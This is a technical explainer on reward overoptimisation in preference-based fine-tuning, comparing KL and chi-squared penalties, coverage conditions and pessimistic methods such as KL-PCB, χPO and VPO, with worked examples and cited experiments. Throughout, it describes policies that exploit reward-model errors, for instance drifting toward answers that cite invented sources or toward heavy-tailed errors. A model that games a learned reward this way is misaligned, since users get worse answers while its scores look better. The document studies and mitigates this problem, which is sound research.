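To cover every β, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally likely prompt with the same reference probabilities. The learned reward is correct on this prompt. The safe response has a small reward of log 2/(2 log n), which is 0.075 for n = 100, and the other responses have zero reward. The policy needs a small β to collect this small reward, but a large β to do well on the original prompt. If β is at most 1/(2 log n), which is 0.109 for n = 100, the policy loses at least 1/16 against "always safe". If β is larger, the policy gives the safe response to the new prompt at most two-thirds of the time, so it loses at least 0.0125 averaged over both prompts.

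A loss of 0.0125 is small, but the argument is about how slowly it shrinks as the number of comparisons, n, grows. This part of the loss falls as 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring n, for example from 100 to 10,000. A loss proportional to 1/√n would fall to a tenth over the same range. Huang and colleagues achieve that faster rate by adding a penalty based on chi-squared divergence.

### The price of a rare response

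The policy can fail at small β because the KL penalty grows only logarithmically as a response becomes rarer under the reference. If a policy moves all its probability onto a response that the reference gives with probability p, the penalty is β log(1/p). In the example, this penalty is 5.3β for the bad response and 0.7β for the safe one, a difference of 4.6β. The bad response's learned reward is higher by 0.5, so the two responses are equally likely at β = 0.5/4.6 ≈ 0.109, the threshold that Huang and colleagues use. Below this threshold, the bad response is more likely.

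The penalty grows much more slowly than the uncertainty. Suppose p falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The coverage coefficient of a policy that always gives this response then rises a thousandfold, but the penalty only doubles, from 6.9β to 13.8β. At β = 0.05 the larger penalty is 0.69, which an overestimate of 0.7 outweighs.

The rarity of individual texts gives even less protection than this suggests, because a policy can spread its probability over a whole set of responses in proportion to the reference. The penalty is then β log(1/p), where p is the set's total probability under the reference. Suppose 1% of the reference's answers cite invented sources. Each of those texts may be rarer than one in a billion, but the penalty for giving only answers of that kind is 4.6β. At β = 0.1 this is 0.46, which may be too small to deter the policy if the reward model overrates the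 whole group.

A small divergence also does not mean that every probability ratio is small. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the ratio for a response y can be as large as about exp(KL/π(y | x)). For example, a policy can give one response 10% of the time, 22,000 times as often as the reference does, with a divergence of only 0.9. The average error measured on reference samples could then be negligible even if a tenth of the new policy's responses are bad.

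### Why DPO can drift further

All of this assumes that training finds the exact Gibbs policy. DPO may not, because its loss contains the ratio π/π_ref only for responses in the dataset. PPO's penalty also covers any response that the policy starts to give often. Song and colleagues show that this difference can matter a great deal.

Their example has three responses, and the reference policy gives only the first two. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for those two, so halving both leaves the loss unchanged and frees half of the total probability for the third. Moving that half to the third response makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. The problem remains even if the reward encoded in the policy must be within 0.01 of the true reward on both covered responses, which is a stricter condition than the loss imposes. At β = 0.1, each of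 their probabilities can still be 9.5% too low, in which case the policy gives the third response 9.5% of the time. The Gibbs policy never gives the third response, because it multiplies that response's reference probability of zero by a finite number.

A real language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence is finite, but it can be very large. Song and colleagues prove a guarantee for DPO that weakens in proportion to the largest probability ratio any policy could have with the reference. For methods that apply the penalty to the policy's own samples, their guarantee depends only on policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 1/β, because at the optimum the penalty can't exceed the gain in learned reward. This limit requires a bounded reward model. Developers can clip or normalise a separate reward model's scores,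 but the reward encoded in a DPO policy has no natural bound.

Sampling from the policy doesn't remove KL's weakness, which is that a policy with bounded divergence can still have exponentially large ratios. Song and colleagues therefore conjectured that single-policy coverage would not be enough even for methods that sample from the policy. The four-response example supports their conjecture when performance is measured by true reward.

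Song and colleagues tested the role of sampling by adding a KL penalty, computed on fresh samples from the policy, to the DPO loss. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), needs no new preference labels. They trained Pythia models to write summaries of up to 53 tokens and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
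| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fall in KL is many times larger than the variation between the three training runs. The improvement in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where each method's standard deviation is about 2.5 points. When training continued for five passes through the data, HyPO also kept the policy closer to the reference than DPO did. PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO on this task.

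### Measured overoptimisation

In a real system nobody knows the true reward, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised policies against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They recorded both scores as the policies moved away from the reference. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

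For reinforcement learning, the change in gold score fits the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL.

The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its shape relative to the peak is the same for any positive a and b. The policy keeps 61% of the maximum gain at four times the KL of the peak, and none of it at 7.4 times.

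Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. This fits the theory, since the Gibbs policy has the highest *learned* reward of any policy at the same KL divergence from the reference. The penalty could still limit how far the policy moved. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence.

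Methods without a separate reward model follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The formula's error is half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent the win rate from declining.

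The 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data without finding a simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

The theory assumes that the responses' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws is about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. Responses outside the dataset are no better than average in expectation, because nothing is known about them. The policy's expected gain is therefore limited to about the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log 2M).

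In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains, with and without noise in the labels. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by only about 41%.

The law also suggests letting the KL budget grow in proportion to log M, because moving the policy entirely onto a response with reference probability 1/M takes a divergence of log M. A dataset of M comparisons is likely to contain such a response only once or twice, so a larger budget mainly gives the policy access to responses that nobody has compared. However, log M is better treated as an upper limit than as a safe setting. In the four-response example, log 100 is 4.6, but true reward peaked at a divergence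 of about 0.5. The theory also assumes that a reward model learns nothing from a comparison about responses outside it, whereas real reward models generalise, sometimes wrongly.

### Errors that more data do not remove

The constructed examples so far depend on gaps in the data, which more data can close. If the reference probabilities in the four-response example stay fixed and people make 1,000 comparisons instead of 100, the chance that neither rare response appears falls from 13% to about two in a billion. Developers can then use a smaller β.

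Some errors remain however much data people collect. Judges may consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, or the reward model may be unable to represent what they value. Suppose a type of answer makes up 1% of the reference's output and is worthless, but the judges' choices imply a reward of 1. Every other answer has a reward of 0.5, which the model estimates correctly. The Gibbs policy at β = 0.1 gives the worthless type 60% of the time, even with unlimited comparisons. Keeping it below half the output requires β above about 0.11. Experiments with a gold model can show errors due to the reward model's limits, because a small proxy may never match the gold model exactly. They can't show errors in human judgement, since the gold score is the truth by definition.

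The damage from a permanent error also depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose that, across the reference policy's responses, the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances τ² and σ². The Gibbs policy then raises the average true reward by τ²/β and the average error by σ²/β. Half or more of the apparent improvement may be false, but the true reward still rises as β falls. Very large errors do little harm here because they are so rare that the KL divergence needed to reach an error of size t grows with t², while the gain in learned reward grows only with t.

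This breaks down if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) studies this case. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t². Then about one in 10¹² of the reference's responses has an error above a million. A policy could follow the reference 99.9% of the time and give one of these responses the other 0.1% of the time. Its learned reward would rise by about 1,000, while its KL divergence from the reference would be only about 0.02. Its true reward would hardly change, because the policy would still almost always answer as the reference does.

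Raising β doesn't help in this case. The KL penalty for reaching an error of size t is about 2β log t, which is smaller than t for every large enough t. The sum Z in the Gibbs formula is infinite at every β, so the penalised problem has no best policy, and the learner can always score higher by going further into the tail. A small KL divergence is then no evidence that the learned reward reflects real quality. Clipping the scores to a fixed range rules out this extreme case, but it would not have helped in the four-response example, where every score was already between 0 and 1.

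## How does subtracting uncertainty from the reward help with a fixed dataset?

The policies in the last section failed because they moved towards responses that the reward model scored too highly. Pessimism lowers the scores enough that, with high probability, no response has a score above its true reward.

Let b(x, y) be an error bar on the plain estimate r̂, wide enough that |r̂ − r*| ≤ b for every response with high probability. The pessimistic learner replaces r̂ with r_low = r̂ − b and outputs the Gibbs policy of r_low. In the two-term bound on the gap, the overestimate on the learned policy's own responses, E_π̂[r_low − r*], is then at most zero. The other term is the amount by which r_low underestimates the comparison policy's responses, and this is at most 2b. Hence

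J_β(π) − J_β(π̂) ≤ 2 E_π[b].

Only the comparison policy π appears on the right side of the bound. If the dataset contains plenty of the responses that π gives, the learned policy does nearly as well as π, even if the data cover other responses poorly. The bound holds for every π at once, so the learned policy does nearly as well as the best well-covered policy, and the learner doesn't need to know which policy that is.

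In the earlier example with safe, good, bad and useless responses, two reward functions fit the data equally well when the good and bad responses are missing from the 100 comparisons. A pessimistic learner assigns each response the lower of its two possible scores, which is 0.5 for the safe response and 0 for the others. At β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy then chooses the safe response more than 99.9% of the time and earns about 0.5, compared with 0.002 for a learner that picked the wrong reward function.

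### A baseline for comparisons

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the claim that r_low never exceeds r* makes sense only relative to a baseline, which can be one fixed response or an average over several. Pessimism then means that r_low(x, y) is at most the true reward of y minus the true reward of the baseline. The bound on the gap still holds, because the baseline's reward cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's.

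The width of the error bars depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose three responses are about equally good, and people compare A with B 100 times and B with C four times. After N comparisons between two such responses, the estimated difference in their rewards has a standard error of about 2/√N, which is 0.2 for A and B and 1.0 for B and C. Nobody compared A with C directly, so the estimate for that pair combines both errors, and its standard error is √(0.2² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.02.

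With B as the baseline, A has a small error bar and C a large one, as we would want. With C as the baseline, A and B both have error bars of about 1 and C has none, so pessimism would favour C, the response with the fewest comparisons. The guarantee would still hold, but it would be almost useless for a comparison policy that gives A or B. Zhu and colleagues (2023) recommend using the features that appear most often in the data as the baseline. Xiong and colleagues typically use the average features of the reference policy's responses. No baseline helps if the responses fall into groups that no comparisons connect.

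### Two methods for linear rewards

The pessimistic maximum likelihood method of Zhu and colleagues applies to rewards of the form w·φ(x, y), where φ is a known vector of d features and w is a vector of unknown weights. In a language model, φ would usually be the output of the pretrained network with its last layer removed. The method has four steps.

1. Fit the weights ŵ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
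2. For each comparison, take the difference z between the two feature vectors. Add up the matrices zzᵀ, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, to get a matrix M. M is large in directions in which the compared responses often differed.
3. Keep every weight vector w with (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ c², where c is of order √(d + log(1/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights are in this set.
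4. Score each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set, relative to the baseline, and output the policy with the highest score.

The set is an ellipsoid, so the lowest value has a formula. If a is the policy's average feature vector minus the baseline's, the score is

a·ŵ − c √(aᵀM⁻¹a).

The square root is larger when the comparisons give less information about the direction a. Relative to any other policy, the method loses true reward of order at most c√(aᵀM⁻¹a), with the square root computed for that other policy. With a fixed sampling distribution, M grows in proportion to n, so this bound falls as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In their four-response counterexample, the pessimistic method's loss also falls as 1/√n.

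This method has no KL penalty. Xiong and colleagues add one and offer two ways to subtract the uncertainty. The first way keeps a single uncertainty term for the whole policy and maximises

E_π[r̂] − c √(aᵀM⁻¹a) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second way is to compute the square root separately for each response, subtract it from that response's score and take the Gibbs policy of the result. Both ways guarantee that the penalised gap is at most 2c times the comparison policy's uncertainty, which again falls as 1/√n.

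The whole-policy version has the tighter bound because errors on different responses can cancel. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and their features differ from the baseline by equal and opposite amounts. An error in the weights then raises one response's score exactly as much as it lowers the other's, so the policy's average score is still right. The whole-policy version therefore subtracts nothing, while the per-response version penalises both responses.

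The whole-policy version also has a safety property if the baseline is the reference policy's average features. The reference policy's own uncertainty is then zero, so with high probability the learned policy's KL-penalised value is at least that of the reference, whatever the data cover. This means the learned policy's true reward is higher than the reference's by at least β KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref). The per-response version lacks this property but is easier to use, since developers can pass the lowered scores to PPO without changing the algorithm.

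### How pessimism keeps the squared error

Neither of these guarantees uses the result that, with a KL penalty, the gap depends on the squared error. That result averages the squared error under an intermediate policy π_γ, which the data might cover poorly. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that pessimism removes this difficulty. Its algorithm is KL-PCB (KL-regularised pessimistic contextual bandits).

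The proof uses the same path of Gibbs policies π_s as before, now running from the true reward to r_low. Let Δ = r_low − r*, which is zero or negative for every response. The most underrated responses have the largest Δ², and they are the ones that lose probability along the path. The average squared error therefore falls at every step:

d/ds E_{π_s}[Δ²] = Cov_{π_s}(Δ², Δ)/β ≤ 0.

It is largest at the start of the path, where the policy is π*. Substituting this into the exact formula for the gap gives

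J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/(2β)) E_π*[Δ²] ≤ (2/β) E_π*[b²].

Without pessimism, Δ is positive for some responses. As these responses gain probability along the path, the average squared error can grow. The 1/n guarantees for the plain estimate therefore either assume all-policy coverage or include a factor that is exponential in 1/β.

The learner now has two bounds, 2 E_π*[b] and (2/β) E_π*[b²], and the smaller one applies. If b is 0.01 for every response and β is 0.1, the bounds are 0.02 and 0.002. They are equal at β = 0.01, and below that the first is smaller.

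For a general class of N reward functions, KL-PCB fits r̂ by least squares and sets

b(x, y) ≈ √(log N / n) × D(x, y).

Here D(x, y)² is the 2024 two-stage method's disagreement ratio between candidate functions, taken at a single response. That method needed the ratio to be small for every response, but KL-PCB only needs its average under π*, written D²_π*, to be small. About D²_π* log N/(βε) samples then guarantee a gap of ε. Zhao and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs about C* log N/(βε) samples in the worst case, where C* is the largest ratio of π* to π_ref. Single-policy coverage is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the 1/ε rate, although the two results measure coverage differently.

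### KL-PCB by hand

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study the case with no features, where each response to each prompt has its own unrelated reward. The dataset records a noisy reward for each sampled response instead of a comparison. With S prompts and A responses per prompt, their version of KL-PCB counts how many times N each response appears, averages its observed rewards and subtracts

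b = √(4 log(2SA/δ)/N).

A response that never appears gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, for a score of −1. The output is the Gibbs policy of these scores.

This example has one prompt and five responses, which the reference produces 60%, 30%, 9.94%, 0.05% and 0.01% of the time. The dataset has 10,000 observations, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and δ = 0.05, so b = √(21.2/N). Response D has a true reward of 0.2, but its five observations average 1.00. An average at least that high has a probability of about 4%. The last three columns show policies at β = 0.05.

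| Response | Times seen | True reward | Average | Penalty | Score | Plain estimate | KL-PCB | Best policy π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| B | 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 2.3% | 20.5% | 4.9% |
| C | 995 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 27.9% | 72.1% | 88.9% |
| D | 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.06 | −1.06 | 69.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
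| E | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

The plain estimate leads the policy to D, for a true reward of 0.35. KL-PCB avoids D and earns 0.64, compared with 0.70 for the best policy. In penalised value, the plain estimate's policy falls short of the best policy by 0.50, and KL-PCB's by 0.013.

Even when the penalty works, it makes KL-PCB give too little probability to C, the best of the well-observed responses. The reference produces C less often than A or B, so C's penalty is larger. If D's average had been accurate, the plain estimate would have had a gap of only 0.003, smaller than KL-PCB's.

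D also scores lower than E, which nobody has observed. This is an artefact of the formula, since a reward between 0 and 1 can't be −1.06. Raising every negative score to 0 would keep the scores below the true rewards and make them more accurate.

### Two rates, and where they meet

The reference policy produces a given response to a given prompt about nρ(x)π_ref(y | x) times in n observations, where ρ(x) is the prompt's frequency. Its squared penalty is roughly one over that number, leaving out logarithmic factors. Averaging over π* gives

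E_π*[b²] ≈ (1/n) Σ π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ SAC*/n,

with the sum running over all prompts and responses. Putting this into the two bounds on the gap produces the rates that Ji and colleagues prove.

- With a strong penalty, β ≥ √(SAC*/n), the gap is at most about SAC*/(βn).
- With a weak penalty, β ≤ √(SAC*/n), the gap is at most about √(SAC*/n).

Suppose there are 10 prompts with 10 responses each, C* = 10 and β = 0.1. Then SAC* is 1,000 and, ignoring constants and logarithms, the crossover is at n = 1,000/0.1² = 100,000 observations. With 10,000 observations, the penalty counts as weak and the gap is about 0.32. At the crossover, the gap is about 0.1, the same as β. With a million observations, it falls to 0.01, whereas the slower rate would give 0.03.

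Ji and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match both rates up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better than KL-PCB in the worst case. The hard problems differ between the two regimes. With a strong penalty, π* spreads its probability over many responses, and the learner has to estimate the reward of each one. The proof sets about half the rewards slightly above or below 1/2, by an amount too small to detect from the data, so the learner gets many of them wrong and the losses add up.

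With a weak penalty, the hard problems have several responses tied for best. The KL penalty makes π* spread its probability over all of them, which keeps C* small. In the main construction, a third of the A responses are best and the reference gives every response equally often, so C* is about 3 regardless of A. But each response gets only n/A observations, so it is hard for the learner to tell which responses are best. Earlier lower bounds used problems with only two responses, so they didn't show this dependence on A.

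These rates remove the factor of exp(1/β) in the bound for the plain estimate, but they depend on C*, which can itself be as large as exp(1/β) when the data come from the reference policy. Pessimism therefore helps most when π* stays much closer to the reference than the worst case allows. In the hand-worked example, π* gives E 4.9% of the time and the reference gives it 0.01% of the time, so C* is about 488, while exp(1/β) is 485 million.

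The factor A is also too large for the bound to be useful for a language model, which can produce far more texts than any dataset contains. A useful guarantee for language models must rely on similar responses having similar rewards, as the bounds with features or D² do.

Ji and colleagues prove the matching rates only for direct observations of reward. Zhao and colleagues extend the general version of KL-PCB to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model and again get a 1/ε rate under single-policy coverage. The methods for linear rewards also use comparisons, but their guarantees have only the slower rate. With comparisons, counting how often a response appears would not work as a measure of uncertainty. A response might appear in 400 comparisons, all against one other response that is compared with nothing else, and its reward relative to the baseline would still be unknown.

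### Forward KL and problems with several steps

Some training methods reverse the arguments of the penalty and use KL(π_ref ‖ π), called forward KL, which is large when the policy drops responses that the reference often gives. The best policy is then

π*(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x)/(λ − r*(x, y)),

where λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen for each prompt to make the probabilities add up to one. The ratio to the reference no longer has a limit of exp(1/β). With two responses whose rewards are 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, this policy gives the better response more than half the time, however rare it is under the reference. Coverage is therefore a more serious problem than with the usual penalty.

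Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, adapt KL-PCB to this penalty and raise negative scores to 0. The squared error need not shrink along the path of policies in this case, so they use a different proof, which bounds the gap by

(2/β) E_π*[(π*/π_ref) Δ²].

The extra probability ratio makes the required number of samples, SA(C*)²/(βε), grow with the square of C*. Their lower bound of SA/(βε) matches the 1/ε rate but does not settle whether the square is necessary. For two responses, they also show that the error falls more slowly, as 1/√n, when the penalty is weak.

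In a problem with H steps, each action affects the situations that follow, so an error at a late step distorts the estimates for earlier ones. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study Q-learning, which updates an estimate of each action's future value after every recorded step. With a KL penalty and no pessimism, their bound on the number of samples is proportional to

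exp(H(H + 1)/β) H⁸SAC*/(βε).

With three steps and β = 0.5, the exponential factor is about 26 billion. The pessimistic version subtracts a penalty that shrinks as an action appears more often, and it never lowers an estimate from one update to the next. Its bound is proportional to H⁷SAC*/(βε), with no exponential factor. Both bounds are upper bounds, so they don't prove that Q-learning without pessimism needs that many more samples.

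### What pessimism cannot fix

Pessimism can't find a good response that the data never contained. In the hand-worked example, E has the highest true reward, but KL-PCB gives it the same score as it would give any other unseen response. About 37% of datasets of that size contain no example of E, and no offline method could learn from them that E is good. Even ten examples would not be enough for KL-PCB, because if their average were exactly 0.9, the penalty would be 1.46 and the score −0.56.

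The error bars also cover only the uncertainty from having a finite dataset. They rely on the true reward being one of the candidate functions and on the feedback being unbiased. If judges consistently overrated D by 0.8 in a million judgements, D's penalty would be only 0.005, too small for pessimism to protect against the error.

The learner also has to compute b, which has an explicit formula for counts and linear features but not for a neural reward model. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with such a model, and point to approximations from offline reinforcement learning.

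## Can caution be built into the training loss without estimating uncertainty?

An error bar for a response has to cover every score that a plausible reward model could give it. For linear rewards, the plausible weights form an ellipsoid, and a formula gives the lowest score. For a network with billions of weights, the settings that fit the comparisons about equally well have no simple shape. Developers would have to retrain the network for each response, pushing that response's score down while still fitting the data, to find its lowest plausible score. The result might be useless, because a flexible network can fit all the comparisons and still give an unseen response almost any score. Treating the last hidden layer as fixed features makes the formula usable again but ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024)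 names this difficulty as a key reason why methods such as DPO contain no pessimism.

Several groups have instead looked for losses whose solution is cautious even though nobody computes an error bar.

### A penalty that grows with coverage

When a policy moves away from the reference, the reward model's average error on its responses can grow by a factor of up to √C(π), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues base their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), on the fact that this coefficient is a divergence in disguise. They define the chi-squared divergence as half the mean squared distance of the probability ratio from 1:

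χ²(π) = ½ E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = (C(π) − 1)/2.

Penalising this divergence therefore penalises poor coverage directly. As a response becomes rarer, the penalty grows as fast as the coverage coefficient, whereas the KL penalty grows only logarithmically. It is about 500 for a policy that always gives a one-in-a-thousand response, and about 500,000 for one in a million. Close to the reference, the two divergences are almost equal. Consistent with this, *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds KL strictly worse in the worst case, but only slightly different when the policies cannot move far from the reference.

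To see why this amounts to pessimism, let q be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on reference samples, after removing any constant shift for each prompt. Call a policy's average reward minus the reference policy's its gain. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward model overstates a policy's gain by at most √(2χ²(π)) × q. For any β, this is at most

β χ²(π) + q²/(2β),

because the difference between the two expressions is a perfect square. So if the learner subtracts β χ²(π) from the learned gain, the result exceeds the true gain by at most q²/(2β), whichever policy it considers. The penalty cancels the part of the error that depends on the policy. A KL penalty can't do this, because it doesn't limit the coverage coefficient in the same way.

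The policy with the highest penalised gain then falls short of any comparison policy π, in true reward, by at most

√(2χ²(π)) × q + β χ²(π) + q²/(2β).

As β increases, one of the last two terms grows and the other shrinks. A large β makes the learner too cautious to match π, and a small β lets it exploit errors. The bound is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives 2q√(C(π) − 1). This no longer depends on the learned policy's own coverage coefficient. With q = 0.01 and a comparison policy whose coverage coefficient is 2, the gap is at most 0.02.

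The chi-squared penalty also makes the best policy's ratio to the reference grow linearly with the reward, rather than exponentially as under the KL penalty. The ratio is 1 + (r(x, y) − t(x))/β, cut off at zero, where t(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1 this limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty, and at β = 0.01 it is still only 101.

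### One changed line in DPO

DPO works because the reward can be read off the ratio π/π_ref. A pure chi-squared penalty breaks this, since every reward below the cut-off gives the same ratio of zero. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty alongside the new one. The KL part stops any probability from reaching zero, and the reward that a policy implies becomes, up to a constant for each prompt,

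β φ(π/π_ref), where φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO has log z here. The χPO loss is otherwise the same:

L_χPO(π) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(clip[β φ(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β φ(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))]),

where clip limits the difference to between −2 and 2 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For small ratios, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves like DPO. For large ones, the linear term dominates. If a policy doubles a ratio from 100 to 200 at β = 0.01, the implied reward rises by 0.007 in DPO and by 1.007 in χPO, which is more than the whole range of the true reward. A few comparisons are enough to justify the first increase, but no evidence about rewards between 0 and 1 could justify the second.

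Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitably tuned β, χPO comes within ε of the true reward of any policy π after about C(π) log N/ε² comparisons, where N is the number of candidate policies. The guarantee requires only single-policy coverage and holds for a general class of policies, but its constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The limit on the ratio alone does not explain this result, because putting a maximum ratio of about 1/β into the older all-policy bound would give a gap that shrinks only as n^(−1/3) with n comparisons, instead of 1/√n.

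β has to be tuned because its best value depends on C(π), which is unknown for the policy one wants to match. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works whichever policy that is, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with C(π)². When C(π) is 100, that is a hundred times as many as with the best β. The theorem also assumes that the candidates include the best policy under the mixed penalty, that the implied rewards are bounded, and that the comparisons come from the reference policy.

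In the four-response example, where the learned reward swaps the good and bad responses, χPO gives these results:

| β | Safe | Bad | True reward, χPO | True reward, KL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.1% | 0.7% | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| 0.2 | 78.2% | 1.7% | 0.393 | 0.416 |
| 0.1 | 93.4% | 2.9% | 0.467 | 0.201 |
| 0.05 | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0.474 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.380 | 0.000 |

At large β, χPO does slightly worse because it adds a second penalty to the first. But with χPO, β can be small enough for the policy to drop the useless response without shifting sharply to the bad one. At its best β, about 0.07, χPO loses 0.02 against "always safe", compared with 0.08 for the best KL-penalised policy. The difference grows with the size of the dataset, because on the two-prompt version χPO's loss falls as 1/√n instead of 1/log n.

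These results depend on the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be circular, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then guarantee finding such a policy from single-policy coverage alone, even with only two candidate preference models and unlimited data. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to labels that are corrupted or randomised for privacy.

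### χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, using a Pythia model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries against the dataset's own on 512 prompts. The ranges are standard errors over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
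| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally well at the usual settings for DPO, β = 0.05 and one pass. χPO is better at tolerating bad settings. At β = 0.005, DPO collapses, whereas χPO still wins about half the time. But χPO loses 8 points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05, so it reduces overoptimisation without eliminating it.

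The experiment tests the theory less closely than it appears to. Large ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used a more general link, z^α + γ log z, with extra clipping, and searched over two values each of α and γ. In five of the six settings, the reported run used the fourth root of z instead of z. The fourth root corresponds to a divergence between KL and chi-squared, for which they expect a similar guarantee with a slower rate. DPO had no extra parameters to tune. χPO's β also multiplies a second penalty, so the same β does not mean the same strength of regularisation in both methods.

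### Training against the worst plausible reward

Instead of changing the penalty on the policy, the learner can choose a different reward function. Many functions fit a finite dataset about equally well. The ones to avoid are those that promise a very high value to some policy, because that promise may rest on responses that nobody compared. So the learner can choose the reward function that minimises

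L(r) + α max_π J_β(π; r),

where L(r) is the usual loss on the comparisons, J_β(π; r) is the penalised value of π when r supplies the reward, and α sets the degree of caution. The second term charges a reward function for the value of its own best policy.

This looks expensive, since it puts a full policy optimisation inside the training of the reward model. Cen and colleagues show that it reduces to one extra term in the DPO loss. The value of the best policy is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. Comparisons don't fix the level of the reward, so we can require its average to be zero under some baseline policy. The formula behind DPO writes the reward as β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Since this must average zero over the baseline's responses, the average of β log Z(x) equals −β E_base[log(π_r/π_ref)]. Dropping the part that doesn't depend on π_r leaves the loss

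L_DPO(π) − αβ E_base[log π(y | x)].

The new term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses, so training a model to imitate well-covered responses while it learns from comparisons is a form of pessimism. If the baseline is the reference policy, the term is a forward KL penalty. The preferred responses in the data are another common baseline. Cen and colleagues call the method value-incentivized preference optimisation (VPO), and its online version reverses the sign of the new term to encourage exploration.

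Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) independently derived the same kind of loss in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* and illustrated it with three responses. The reference policy gives a and b 45% of the time each and c 10%. The dataset has a single comparison, in which a beat b. As in Song and colleagues' example, the DPO loss doesn't stop probability from moving to the third response, so a policy that gives a and c half the time each minimizes the loss, although c is the worst response. Adding the supervised term log π(a) to the objective makes the policy give a every time. Changing β would not have helped, because in DPO it only rescales each comparison's gradient, whereas the supervised term adds a gradient in a new direction.

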